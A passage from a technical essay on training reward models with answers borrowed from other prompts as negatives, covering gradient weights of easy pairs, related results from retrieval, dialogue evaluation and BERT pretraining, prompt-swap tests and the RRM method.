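r(x,y) = log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) + c(x)
```

so the score measures what distinguishes the chosen answers from whatever the developer set against them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, reach this view from the other direction. They treat rejected answers as draws from a proposal distribution and show that DPO's loss is ranking noise-contrastive estimation with a single draw. The choice of proposal then becomes something to design, and they favour answers to which the current model gives a high score.

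Word embeddings offer an early example of such a design choice. As Ma and Collins recount, word2vec learned vectors for words by contrasting a word's real neighbours with random words, drawn in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4. This makes common words rarer among the negatives than sampling by plain frequency would. In a reward model, the same choice would replace −log p(y) with −¾ log p(y), up to a constant. An answer that makes up one in 10,000 of the pool would then have an advantage of 4.7, instead of 6.2, over one that makes up one in 20. In the two-prompt example, "29 days" would gain a lead of a quarter of log 9, or 0.55, over "28 days", because it would be rejected slightly less often than under plain frequency sampling. This works only when the code can detect repeated answers, which is easy for single words and hard for paragraphs.

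Van den Oord and colleagues found that the choice of negatives affects what a network learns. They trained a network to distinguish the true continuation of a speech recording from random pieces of audio, then tested how accurately a simple classifier could use the network's features to identify which of 41 speech sounds was being made. Accuracy was 57.3 per cent when the random pieces came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, 64.6 per cent when they came from other recordings by the same speaker, and 65.2 per cent when they came from the same recording. Accuracy was probably lower with mixed speakers because the network could rule out a piece in a different voice without attending closely to the sounds. A change of subject could similarly make a mismatched answer easy to rule out.

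Closer negatives do not always help, because they can still differ from the chosen answers in an irrelevant respect. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which a person wrote the chosen caption for each image and the policy wrote the rejected one. By the formula, the score should measure how much likelier a caption is to come from a person than from the policy. On Multimodal RewardBench, where both answers come from models, the reward model got 36 per cent of comparisons right, which is worse than chance. When it selected from 16 captions, its choices contained more hallucinated content than random choices in all four test settings. It had learned to recognise human authorship, and the more human-looking of two model-written answers tended to be worse.

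A reward model trained in the usual way does not correct for q, the distribution its negatives come from, so its score still contains −log q(y|x) after any number of negatives. Gutmann and Hyvärinen show that the choice of noise matters less as the number of noise samples grows, and not at all in the limit, but they know the noise distribution and build it into the classifier, so training recovers the data distribution itself. Ma and Collins likewise include log q in the loss. Even for their own method, Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that resembles the data when samples are limited, because a classifier can recognize very different noise without learning much about the data's structure.

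A developer could apply the correction afterwards by estimating p(y) and adding log p(y) to the score. In the two-prompt example, this restores the full lead of log 9. But the corrected score equals log p(y|x), up to the offset. A language model trained on the chosen answers already estimates log p(y|x), so the mismatched pairs have contributed little.

### Generalisation from pretraining

One objection is that no real reward model reaches this optimum. It starts from a language model already trained on a lot of text about calendars, it trains briefly, and it scores new answers by their resemblance to the ones it was trained on. Fan and colleagues report gains on both versions of RewardBench after training on mismatched web text alone, which gives the objection some support.

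Some kinds of generalisation do not help. Suppose every answer has a subject s and a quality q, such as clear writing or careful arithmetic, and that good and bad quality are equally common under all prompts and for all subjects. Then

```
p(s,q|x) / p(s,q)  =  p(s|x)·p(q) / ( p(s)·p(q) )  =  p(s|x) / p(s)
```

and quality drops out. A model that learned about quality from all 10,000 prompts together would find it as common among the rejected answers as among the chosen ones. Mismatched pairs cannot teach a general preference for careful answers over careless ones, however well the model transfers what it learns.

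Correctness, by contrast, depends on both the answer and the prompt. "Lima" is correct for its own prompt but not for the leap-year question. If the pretrained network already has a feature that is 1 when an answer is correct for its prompt and 0 otherwise, that feature separates the training pairs, because it is 1 for 90 per cent of the chosen answers and for almost none of the random ones.

A small calculation shows how this could help. Let the score be a·T + b·C, where T is 1 if the answer is on topic, C is 1 if it is correct, and both weights start at zero. All chosen answers are on topic and 90 per cent of them are correct, while the negatives are neither on topic nor correct. The first step of gradient descent raises b by 0.9 times as much as a. In units of the increase in a, a correct, on-topic answer then scores 1.9, a wrong but on-topic answer 1, and an off-topic, wrong answer 0.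 The model therefore scores "29 days" above "28 days", although no training pair compared them.

So brief training on mismatched pairs can elicit the language model's existing ability to recognize correct answers. The weight on C, b, grew only because correct answers are usually relevant, and T alone could have separated every pair. With unlimited training on draws from the full pool, the rare pairs that compare "29 days" with "28 days" would push b back to zero. Real training stops long before that, partly because easy pairs soon have almost no effect on the weights.

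How much this helps also depends on which features the pretrained network has and how strong they are. If its internal state is the same for "28 days" and "29 days" under the leap-year prompt, C does not exist for that question, and training on mismatched pairs will do almost nothing to create it. Training can also increase the weight on other features, such as word overlap, because an answer to a prompt usually repeats some of the prompt's words and a random answer usually doesn't. "In a leap year, February has 28 days" repeats more of the question than "29 days" does. Whether the right answer scores higher then depends on the relative strength of C and word overlap, and the training pairs never include a case where the two favor different answers.

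## Why easy pairs soon stop teaching

A mismatched pair changes a reward model most at the start of training, when the model has no preference between the two answers. Once the model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, the same pair has almost no effect. The reason is the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss. With m for the margin,

```
d/dm [ −log σ(m) ]  =  −( 1 − σ(m) )  =  −σ(−m)

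gradient of the loss  =  −σ(−m) × gradient of [ r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ]
```

The part in brackets is the direction in which the model's parameters must move to widen the margin. The factor σ(−m) scales the step and equals the probability the model still assigns to the wrong order. We call this factor the pair's gradient weight.

| Margin | Gradient weight | Loss | Pairs needed to match one pair at margin 0 |
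|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 2.13 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 75 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 1,491 |

The loss shifts its weight to difficult pairs without the developer having to pick them out, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* calls "implicit hard-example mining". This only works if the data contains difficult pairs.

A batch of 32 prompts has 992 in-batch negatives. In this example, they are all as easy as a recipe given in answer to a calendar question, and the batch also includes one near miss, "28 days" against "29 days". At first every margin is close to 0, so the easy pairs have a combined gradient weight of 496 and the near miss has 0.5. The easy pairs' total falls to 6.6 when they reach a margin of 5, and to 0.33 at a margin of 8. The near miss then outweighs all 992 of them, and without it the batch would have hardly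 any gradient left. Margins also grow much more slowly as they widen. If each step widens a margin in proportion to the gradient weight, going from 5 to 8 takes about 19 times as many steps as going from 0 to 5.

Many developers train with Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the steps can stay fairly large even when every gradient is tiny. The direction of those steps then depends increasingly on the pairs that the model still can't separate. In mismatched data, many of these pairs contain false negatives, responses that also suit the prompt. If 1 per cent of the 992 negatives are false and the model keeps their pairs near a margin of 0, these 10 or so pairs have a combined weight of about 5, some 15 times that of all the correctly labelled pairs at a margin of 8.

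### A falling loss with the same ranking

The training loss is a poor guide to whether the model is still learning anything useful. If a model doubles all its scores, a margin of 5 between two answers becomes 10, and the loss on that pair falls from 0.0067 to 0.00005, a factor of about 150. But the ranking of answers doesn't change, so best-of-N selection picks the same ones.

Doubling the scores raises the loss only on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. A pair with a margin of −1 goes to −2, and its loss rises from 1.31 to 2.13. Near misses and disputed human comparisons therefore limit the scale of the scores, because the model still ranks some of them wrongly. Mismatched pairs do this much less, because the model soon ranks nearly all of them correctly.

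In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of stretching in reward models trained on 51,200 ordinary preference pairs. The overall size of the parameters in the final linear layer stayed near its starting value of 1, while the distance between the internal states for chosen and rejected answers kept growing, far more for some pairs than for others. They argue that this growth is why reward models keep improving on familiar data while stagnating or getting worse on new prompts and on answers from new language models. To limit it, they add a penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in each batch towards zero. They didn't train on mismatched pairs, but those should encourage stretching at least as much, since stretching raises the loss on so few of them.

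### Topic is enough

A reward model can separate almost every random pair using only the answer's subject or the number of words it shares with the prompt. Once such a shortcut has produced a margin of 8, the pair's gradient weight is only 0.0003, so the model can learn little else from it.

This limits the brief-training argument, in which a pretrained feature for correctness gains weight because correct answers are usually relevant. In that example, the first step raises the weight on correctness by 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, times the step size. At a margin of 8, a step raises it by only 0.0003 times the step size, so random pairs teach whatever they can about correctness early in training.

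Language-model pretraining provides a clean test of the shortcut. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, was trained partly on next-sentence prediction, which meant deciding whether one segment of text followed another. In half of the examples it did, and in the other half the segments came from different documents, which makes them mismatched negatives. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) suspected that this task was too easy because a model could answer by noticing a change of subject. They replaced it with sentence-order prediction, where the negative is the same two consecutive segments in reverse order. Both orders contain the same words on the same subject, so a model has to work out which segment leads to the other.

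They trained a model with 12 million parameters for 125,000 steps under three conditions, with only this extra task differing between them:

| Extra task in training | Accuracy on next-sentence prediction | Accuracy on sentence order | Average over five other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52.4% | 53.3% | 79.0 |
| next-sentence prediction | 90.5% | 52.0% | 79.2 |
| sentence-order prediction | 78.9% | 86.5% | 80.1 |

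The model trained on random segments did very well on its own task but no better than guessing on sentence order. By contrast, a model trained only on segments from the same document could still detect a segment from another document 78.9 per cent of the time. Lan and colleagues conclude that next-sentence prediction teaches a model only to detect topic shifts.

That claim is slightly stronger than the numbers support. A classifier that detected only topic would answer "consecutive" for both orders and score 50 per cent, so the score of 52.0 shows that this one relied mainly on topic, but the network's internal states could still contain some information about order. Any such information was of little use, since the average on the other tasks rose by only 0.2. Sentence-order prediction beat next-sentence prediction on those tasks by only 0.9 points, in one small model. Random segments were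 still used in later pretraining. *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models* (2020) presents an objective that keeps them and adds other sentences from the same paragraph as harder negatives.

### Replies that reuse the right words

Dialogue evaluators are closer to reward models because they score a reply to a conversation. Sai and colleagues trained one on Reddit exchanges and random replies, and built a test on which the topic shortcut fails. They asked annotators to write irrelevant replies that borrow words from the conversation. For example, when a speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute, one adversarial reply is "Push up the window and look out for a minute". Each conversation in the test has five relevant replies, which the evaluator has to separate from either five random replies or five adversarial ones, so random guessing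 would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Training of the evaluator | Accuracy against random replies | Accuracy against adversarial replies |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without dialogue data | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| plus Reddit, with random replies | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| plus the new dataset, with random replies | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| the same, with adversarial replies instead | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| the same, with both kinds | 88.7% | 92.7% |

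In the Reddit stage, training on hundreds of millions of random negatives raised accuracy by 11.5 points against random replies but only 1.7 points against adversarial ones. Further training with random replies from the much smaller new dataset then added 6.9 points on the adversarial test, so the model learned something beyond topic from random negatives. This stage may have helped more because its conversations were cleaner and had several good replies each.

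The accuracy figures also understate the problem, because both tests use the same relevant replies. The evaluator trained on random replies accepted 87.9 per cent of the relevant ones. Combined with the accuracy figures, this implies that it rejected about 89 per cent of random replies but only about 46 per cent of adversarial ones.

Sai and colleagues then damaged the relevant replies to see what the evaluator was using. It still accepted 60 per cent of them when only the nouns were left, which preserved the topic and little else, and 60 per cent when the words were in reverse order. Their version of RUBER, an older evaluator from Tao and colleagues, accepted only 28 per cent of the noun lists but 71 per cent of the reversed replies, so the two networks relied on different shortcuts.

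Because annotators wrote the adversarial replies following set instructions, an evaluator can learn to distrust replies that borrow many words from the conversation. It could then do well on a test made the same way without understanding the replies. One evaluator scored 60.5 per cent against random replies when it had trained only on adversarial ones, compared with 74.7 per cent when it had trained on random ones. The evaluator that trained on both kinds scored well on adversarial replies, which is encouraging, but annotators wrote those replies following the same instructions as the ones in its training data.

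### The same problem in document search

Developers of search models reached a similar conclusion by looking at gradients. In dense retrieval, a model turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how well their numbers match the query's. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, start from the known result that training converges fastest when the chance of drawing a negative is proportional to the size of its gradient. A negative with near-zero loss has a near-zero gradient, so drawing it mostly wastes a training step.

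Almost all randomly sampled negatives are easy, because only a few documents in a large collection are hard to tell from the right one. Xiong and colleagues checked how often the negatives used in training were among the 100 wrong documents that the trained model scored highest. The overlap was zero for random in-batch negatives and 15 per cent for negatives from BM25, a standard search method based on shared words.

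Their own method, ANCE, searches the whole collection with a recent copy of the model and takes negatives from the top 200 results. The overlap starts at 63 per cent and rises towards 100, and the gradients are orders of magnitude larger than those of random negatives. The results below are for MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries. The first score is the average of 1/rank for the first relevant passage, with a query scoring zero if that passage falls outside the top ten. The second is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top thousand.

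| Negatives in training | Top-ten score | Found in top thousand |
|---|---|---|
| random, from the batch | 0.261 | 94.9% |
| the hardest in each batch | 0.256 | 94.3% |
| from BM25 | 0.299 | 92.8% |
| BM25 and random, in equal parts | 0.311 | 95.2% |
| ANCE | 0.330 | 95.9% |

Picking the hardest negative from each random batch did not help, presumably because the batches contained no hard ones. Random negatives gave a worse top ten than BM25 negatives but a better top thousand. They taught the model to separate relevant passages from unrelated ones, but were poor at teaching it how to rank the plausible ones.

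A search engine needs both skills because it has to rank a whole collection, most of which has nothing to do with the query. A reward model in best-of-N selection ranks only candidates that all address the prompt, roughly like a search engine's top ten results. So the case against relying on random negatives should be stronger for reward models than for search, where it is already widely accepted. Wischounig and colleagues, who surveyed 35 papers in 2026, describe random sampling as simple but inefficient and report that in-batch negatives often become too easy as training goes on. Some recent training schemes still use in-batch negatives at first, when the model would not yet benefit from hard ones, and then switch to mined negatives, which include more false negatives.

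### Can many easy negatives drown out a hard one?

Adding more easy negatives can harm a model as well as waste training, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. They trained language models to recommend the next song, book or game from a user's history, using DMPO, a variant of DPO that compares the item the user chose with several others at once. On LastFM, a music dataset, the model had to pick the right item out of 21. It succeeded 62.2 per cent of the time after training with one negative per example, 63.3 per cent with three and 58.5 per cent with fifteen. The training loss kept falling throughout.

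Hu and colleagues also found that the share of negatives that the model rated at least as probable as the right item rose during training from 6.3 to 7.6 per cent. They attribute this to the easy negatives, which are so numerous that they dominate the update, while the difficult ones contribute too little to it.

Most of the conflict comes from where DMPO takes its average. With k negatives and margins m₁ to m_k, there are two ways to combine them:

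```
separate losses:  average of −log σ(m_j)    gradient weight of negative j = σ(−m_j) / k
DMPO:             −log σ(average of m_j)    gradient weight of negative j = σ(−average) / k
```

With separate losses, each negative's gradient weight depends on its own margin. In DMPO, all the negatives share one gradient weight, which depends on their average margin. If fourteen easy negatives each have a margin of 8 and one near miss, which the model ranks wrongly, has a margin of −1, the shared weight depends on the average of 7.4.

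| | Gradient weight of the near miss | Combined gradient weight of the 14 easy negatives |
|---|---|---|
| separate losses | 0.049 | 0.0003 |
| DMPO | 0.00004 | 0.0006 |

With separate losses, the near miss has about 1,200 times as much gradient weight as it has in DMPO. DMPO's gradient nearly vanishes because the average is high, so the one mistake in the example goes uncorrected. This helps explain the damage, since the easy negatives shrink the hard one's gradient along with their own. The in-batch loss that Fan and colleagues use for reward models avoids this particular fault because it has a separate term for each pair.

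Results with other loss functions partly support this reading. S-DPO replaces the plain average with a softmax, which gives more weight to negatives that the model ranks too high. Its accuracy on LastFM rose steadily from 63.9 per cent with one negative to 67.5 per cent with nineteen. But a third loss, MPPO, peaked at 69.2 per cent with five negatives and fell to 66.5 per cent with nineteen, a milder decline than DMPO's.

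Easy negatives can also dominate the update when each pair has a separate loss. A pair's gradient weight shrinks toward zero only after its margin has grown, and 75 pairs at a margin of 5 together still have as much weight as one near miss at 0. DPO measures margins relative to the starting model. At the first step, the model being trained is identical to the starting model, so every margin is 0, and a negative that already has a very low probability gets the same gradient weight as a near miss. The easy negatives then take up most of the update until their margins have grown, even though the model could distinguish them from the preferred responses before training began.

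The gradient weight is only one of two factors in a pair's gradient. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the other factor tends to grow with the distance between the model's internal states for the two answers. Among pairs with nearly equal margins, those with more distant states had larger gradients. "29 days" and a line from a recipe are probably far apart, while "29 days" and "28 days" are probably close together. If the distance is four times as large for the recipe pair, its gradient is four times as large when both margins are 0. The recipe pair's margin must then reach about 2 before its gradient shrinks to that of the other pair at a margin of 0.

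Xie and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing each pair's loss by the pair's distance, relative to a running average. Their experiments used ordinary preference pairs. For a reward model built on the language model gemma-2b-it, accuracy rose from 75.4 to 80.7 per cent on RewardBench's Reasoning subset, where the two answers tend to be closest. Accuracy on the Chat Hard subset fell from 40.4 to 39.8 per cent, so the correction helped with only some fine distinctions.

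The table of gradient weights implies that easy pairs should contribute less gradient as their margins grow, but Hu and colleagues describe a loop in which the model keeps pushing down negatives it already ranks correctly. The loop is plausible for DMPO, where a near miss lowers an example's average margin and so keeps some gradient on every easy negative in it. If each pair had a separate loss, the loop would have to weaken over time.

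Hu and colleagues' remedy, DynamicPO, removes most of the easy negatives before computing the update. If any negatives are more probable than the right item, it trains only on those. Otherwise, it trains on the most probable cluster of negatives. It keeps an average of 3.4 of the fifteen negatives and raises DMPO's accuracy on LastFM from 58.5 to 66.6 per cent, though a little of the gain comes from a smaller adjustment to the strength of DPO's penalty. The effect may not be the same size in reward models, because the model trained here is the recommender itself. The negatives are also other items that the same user might have chosen, so they are more alike than a recipe and a calendar answer.

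## Adding other prompts' answers to human preference data

Developers who add mismatched pairs to human preference data mostly want to stop the reward model from ignoring the prompt. In an ordinary preference pair, both answers respond to the prompt, so a model can often pick the preferred answer without reading the prompt. If people prefer the longer answer to most questions, a model that only counts words will do well in training. But it can't choose between "28 days" and "29 days", which have the same length and style. Researchers have tested for this fault in several ways, and their results at first seem contradictory.

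### Deleting or swapping the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question from the input of four public reward models for mathematics, which estimate the probability that a solution is correct. One is an outcome reward model (ORM), which scores the whole solution. The other three are process reward models (PRMs), which score every step, and Xu and colleagues used the score of the last step. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked one when given the solutions with their own question, no question, or a question from another problem. The table gives the average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

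| Solver, reward model and number of solutions | No selection | Own question | No question | Another problem's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork PRM 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork PRM 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama ORM 8B, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama PRM 8B, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

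The reward models kept most of their benefit without the question. The Llama ORM, for example, raised accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and by 7.4 points without it. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models measure a solution's internal consistency more than whether it solves the problem.

In the last column, however, three of the four models lost all or nearly all of their benefit when given the wrong question. A prompt-blind model would pick the same solution whichever question came with it. A written-out solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, so a reward model can check much of it even when the question is missing, but a wrong question contradicts those numbers. In a related test, changing the numbers in a question moved the scores more than deleting the question did.

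So deleting the question is a weak test of prompt-blindness, at least for long solutions. A short answer such as "29 days" repeats nothing from the question, so a model given only that answer has no information about whether it is right.

### Scoring an answer under a wrong prompt

Swapping prompts also works outside mathematics. When Mao and colleagues swapped prompts, the margins stayed centred on their original values. They split the score into a prompt-free component, determined by the answer alone, and a component that also depends on the prompt.

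Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) report what looks like the opposite result in *Poolwise*. They tested six public reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,038 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset that people had rated for helpfulness. Each model scored every answer under the prompt it was written for and under four random others. The original prompt gave the highest of the five scores in 88 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

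| Reward model | Wrong-prompt penalty | Penalty without the end marker | Own prompt scores highest | Rating slope, own prompt | Rating slope, wrong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 0.51 | 99% | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 2.22 | 98% | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 0.52 | 88% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 0.68 | 99% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
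| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 0.28 | 99% | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 3.37 | 94% | 0.27 | 0.06 |

The wrong-prompt penalty is the average drop in an answer's score when a random prompt replaces its own, measured in standard deviations of the same model's scores for correctly matched answers. A penalty of 3 would put an average answer below nearly all correctly matched ones.

That standard deviation includes differences between prompts, so a model with large prompt-dependent offsets gets a smaller penalty. Tulu's scores vary most between prompts, and these differences account for 64 per cent of their variance. Dividing instead by the spread of scores within prompts raises Tulu's penalty from 1.09 to about 1.8 and the others' to between 4.0 and 5.2. Tulu is still much less sensitive to a wrong prompt than the other models.

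The penalty also depends on the special marker that most chat templates put at the end of the answer, where the reward model produces its score. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed this marker, URM's penalty fell from 3.25 to 0.28, even though the prompt and answer were intact. This is probably because URM was trained to produce a score only at the marker. A tester who left the marker out by mistake could conclude that URM hardly uses the prompt. DPA's penalty didn't change because its template has no such marker.

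Random prompts are easy to reject, but the penalty is smaller when the wrong prompt is closely related to the right one. The penalty was between 1.1 and 2.6 for prompts that a language model wrote to ask for something related, and between 0.7 and 1.3 for prompts that asked only part of the original question. Only 69 to 79 per cent of answers scored higher with the original prompt than with the partial one. Some of this decline is appropriate, because an answer to a whole question often answers part of it too.

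### Knowing the topic and ranking the answers

A reward model can pay a lot of attention to the prompt and still ignore it when it ranks two relevant answers. Suppose a model gives 5 points to any answer on the prompt's topic and 1 more to any answer in a full sentence:

| Answer | Score under the leap-year question | Score under the pancake question |
|---|---|---|
| "In a leap year, February has 28 days." | 6 | 1 |
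| "29 days" | 5 | 0 |
| Margin of the wrong answer over the right one | 1 | 1 |

Both scores fall by 5 under the pancake question, so the model easily passes Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test. The margin between them stays at 1, as in Mao and colleagues' test, and the wrong answer scores higher under both prompts. This model uses the prompt only to detect whether an answer is on topic, which does not help best-of-N selection if every candidate is on topic.

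The rating slopes in the table of six reward models come closer to testing the ranking itself. Each slope measures how much the score difference between two answers to the same prompt increases with the difference in their human ratings, both in standard deviations. When the prompt is replaced with a random one, five of the six models keep between an eighth and a third of their slope, so most of their ability to identify the more helpful answer depends on the prompt. Tulu keeps about three quarters of its slope, which means that much of its preference for helpful answers comes from the answers alone.

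On HelpSteer, an older collection of ratings, the slope became negative for three of the six models when answers were paired with random prompts. These models gave more helpful answers lower scores, perhaps because those answers were more specific to their own prompts and so fit random ones worse.

These results are hard to fully reconcile with the stable margins Mao and colleagues found. They tested a different reward model on two of the datasets it had been trained on, where it may have memorised which answers won. HelpSteer2's validation prompts were mostly new to the six models. Prompt-blind ranking may therefore be more common on familiar pairs than on new ones.

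Reward models also learn to detect relevance without mismatched negatives. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on 6,667 ordinary HelpSteer2 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The model with 0.6 billion parameters scored an answer higher with its own prompt than with any of four random prompts 91 per cent of the time, and the model with 1.7 billion did so 95 per cent of the time. If mismatched pairs improve such a model, they probably do so more by weakening its preference for surface features such as length than by teaching relevance.

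The score can also depend on the prompt through the offset, which doesn't affect how answers to the same prompt are ranked. *Poolwise* is mainly about this offset. It tests how well a reward model selects the best 30 per cent of answers from a pool covering many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each answer's score the average score of reference answers to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale.

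The offset had therefore contained useful information about which prompts had good answers. Mismatched pairs that keep the prompt fixed cannot improve the offset, because it cancels in the margin between the two answers' rewards.

### RRM's causal graph

The best-documented attempt to cure prompt-blindness with mismatched pairs is RRM, short for "robust reward model". Liu and colleagues describe a preference with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first influences the second:

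```
prompt, answer 1, answer 2  →  S   (how much better answer 1 serves the prompt)
answer 1, answer 2          →  A   (artefacts: length, bold type, stock phrases)
S                           →  C   (which answer wins)
A                           →  C   ?
```

For the leap-year question, judging by S would favour "29 days" over "28 days", and judging by A would favour whichever answer is longer or has more bold type. Liu and colleagues want a reward model with no arrow from A to C.

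They show that one cannot always tell from ordinary preference data whether this arrow exists. If the better answer is also the longer one in every pair, a model that uses length fits the data as well as one that uses quality. A model may also learn to use length when the association is weaker, because if 80 per cent of winning answers are longer, picking the longer answer is right 80 per cent of the time.

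To break the association, Liu and colleagues add their eight mismatched pairs to each original pair, along with six tied pairs made from the same foreign answers:

| Origin of the two answers | Pairs per example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| both from this prompt | 1 | the original preference |
| one from this prompt, one from another | 8 | the prompt's own answer wins |
| both from other prompts | 6 | tie |

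The tied pairs train the model to ignore length and bold type when neither answer belongs to the prompt. In the leap-year example, it should give "Lima" and the line about egg whites equal scores.

### Keeping the pairs that the first model got wrong

Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model from Google's Gemma-2-9b-it on about 700,000 preference pairs from eight public collections. The model reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs the probability that one answer is better, instead of scoring each answer separately. They shuffled the order of the answers to keep the model from favouring a position.

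The 14 extra pairs per example would have come to almost 10 million, most of them probably too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues took a random half and ran the first model on it. They kept a pair only if the model's probability differed from the label by at least 0.2, counting a tie as 0.5. They therefore kept a mismatched pair if the model gave the prompt's own answer a probability of 0.8 or less, and a tied pair if it gave either answer at least 0.7.

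This filter addresses the vanishing gradient of easy pairs. With this kind of loss, a pair's gradient weight is the gap between its predicted and labelled probabilities, so the filter removes all pairs whose weight is below 0.2. It kept about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million extra pairs, or roughly 35 per cent. Together with the original pairs, these made a training set of 2.4 million.

Liu and colleagues don't say how many of the pairs that passed the filter were ties. The share could be large, because the first model had never trained on ties and so hadn't been taught to give two irrelevant answers equal chances. The filter also keeps most false negatives. If an answer from another prompt does suit this one, the first model will often score it higher than the original answer or give the two similar chances, so the wrongly labelled pair goes into the final training set.

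Liu and colleagues then trained the robust model on the combined set with the same settings as before. They also repeated the comparison with a smaller starting model, Gemma-2-2b-it.

| RewardBench accuracy | Ordinary model, 9B | RRM, 9B | Ordinary model, 2B | RRM, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 97.2% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% | 42.5% | 49.0% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
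| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% | 72.3% | 70.1% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% | 71.0% | 72.3% |

The largest gain is on Chat Hard, where the rejected answers read well, so it makes sense that a model that relies less on surface features would do better there. The ordinary models scored at or below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they had evidently learned preferences that were useless or misleading on these pairs. RRM removed enough of these preferences to lift the larger model well above chance, but the smaller one still did no better than guessing.

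Reasoning accuracy fell at both model sizes. For the larger model, the error rate rose from 5.4 to 9.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts affect mathematics and code less, which would explain why accuracy did not improve but not why it fell. For the smaller model, they suggest that reasoning can partly be judged without the context. An arithmetic mistake is wrong under any prompt, so a method that discourages the model from judging answers without the prompt could make it worse at spotting such mistakes.

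### Mostly shorter answers

Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to select answers and to train policies. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, which estimates how often a policy's answers beat GPT-4's. One version of the win rate corrects for length, because judges tend to favour long answers. For DPO, they took five answers to each prompt and paired the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest.

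| Reward model and use | Win rate, length-controlled | Win rate, uncorrected | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best of 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM, best of 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| RRM, DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties, DPO | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |
| ODIN, DPO | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |

With DPO, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19.0 points but the uncorrected win rate by only 2.2. The policy's answers won about as often as before with about 30 per cent fewer characters. That is a real improvement, but much of it concerns length, an artefact that developers can also address directly.

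ODIN separates a length score from a quality score during training. It achieved 14.8 of the 19.0 points without using answers from other prompts. RRM's advantage is clearer in the uncorrected win rate, where ODIN fell below the ordinary model. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, ODIN and RRM were about equal at 8.39 and 8.31, compared with 7.27 for the ordinary model.

Leaving out the ties lowered the length-controlled win rate by only 0.8 points and raised the MT-Bench score slightly, from 8.31 to 8.44. The remaining mismatched pairs must therefore account for most of the policies' improvement. Liu and colleagues did not report the reverse experiment, with ties and no mismatched pairs, so the ties might have done nearly as well alone. The comparison also covers only the policies, so it doesn't show whether ties affected Chat Hard or Reasoning.

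To test artefacts other than length, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10 per cent of the chosen answers in the training data and trained both kinds of reward model on the result. They then generated 8 or 64 new answers per prompt, added the phrase to the start of 5 to 50 per cent of them at random, and counted how often each model selected an answer with the phrase. RRM did so less often than the ordinary model with both 8 and 64 answers. A second experiment, with bold type and an emoji, gave a similar result. These tests are more convincing than the win rates, because the developers of a reward model would not normally know which phrase to correct for.

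### Why ignoring the prompt gets half the pairs right

The eight mismatched pairs work against every artefact at once, including those that nobody has noticed. Consider two prompts and their chosen answers:

```
leap-year question:   "29 days" should beat "Fold the egg whites into the batter."
pancake question:     "Fold the egg whites into the batter." should beat "29 days"
```

A prompt-blind model ranks the two answers in the same order both times, so it gets one pair right and the other wrong. If both answers always come from the same pool, it scores 50 per cent on average, whether it relies on length, tone, spelling or anything else in the answers.

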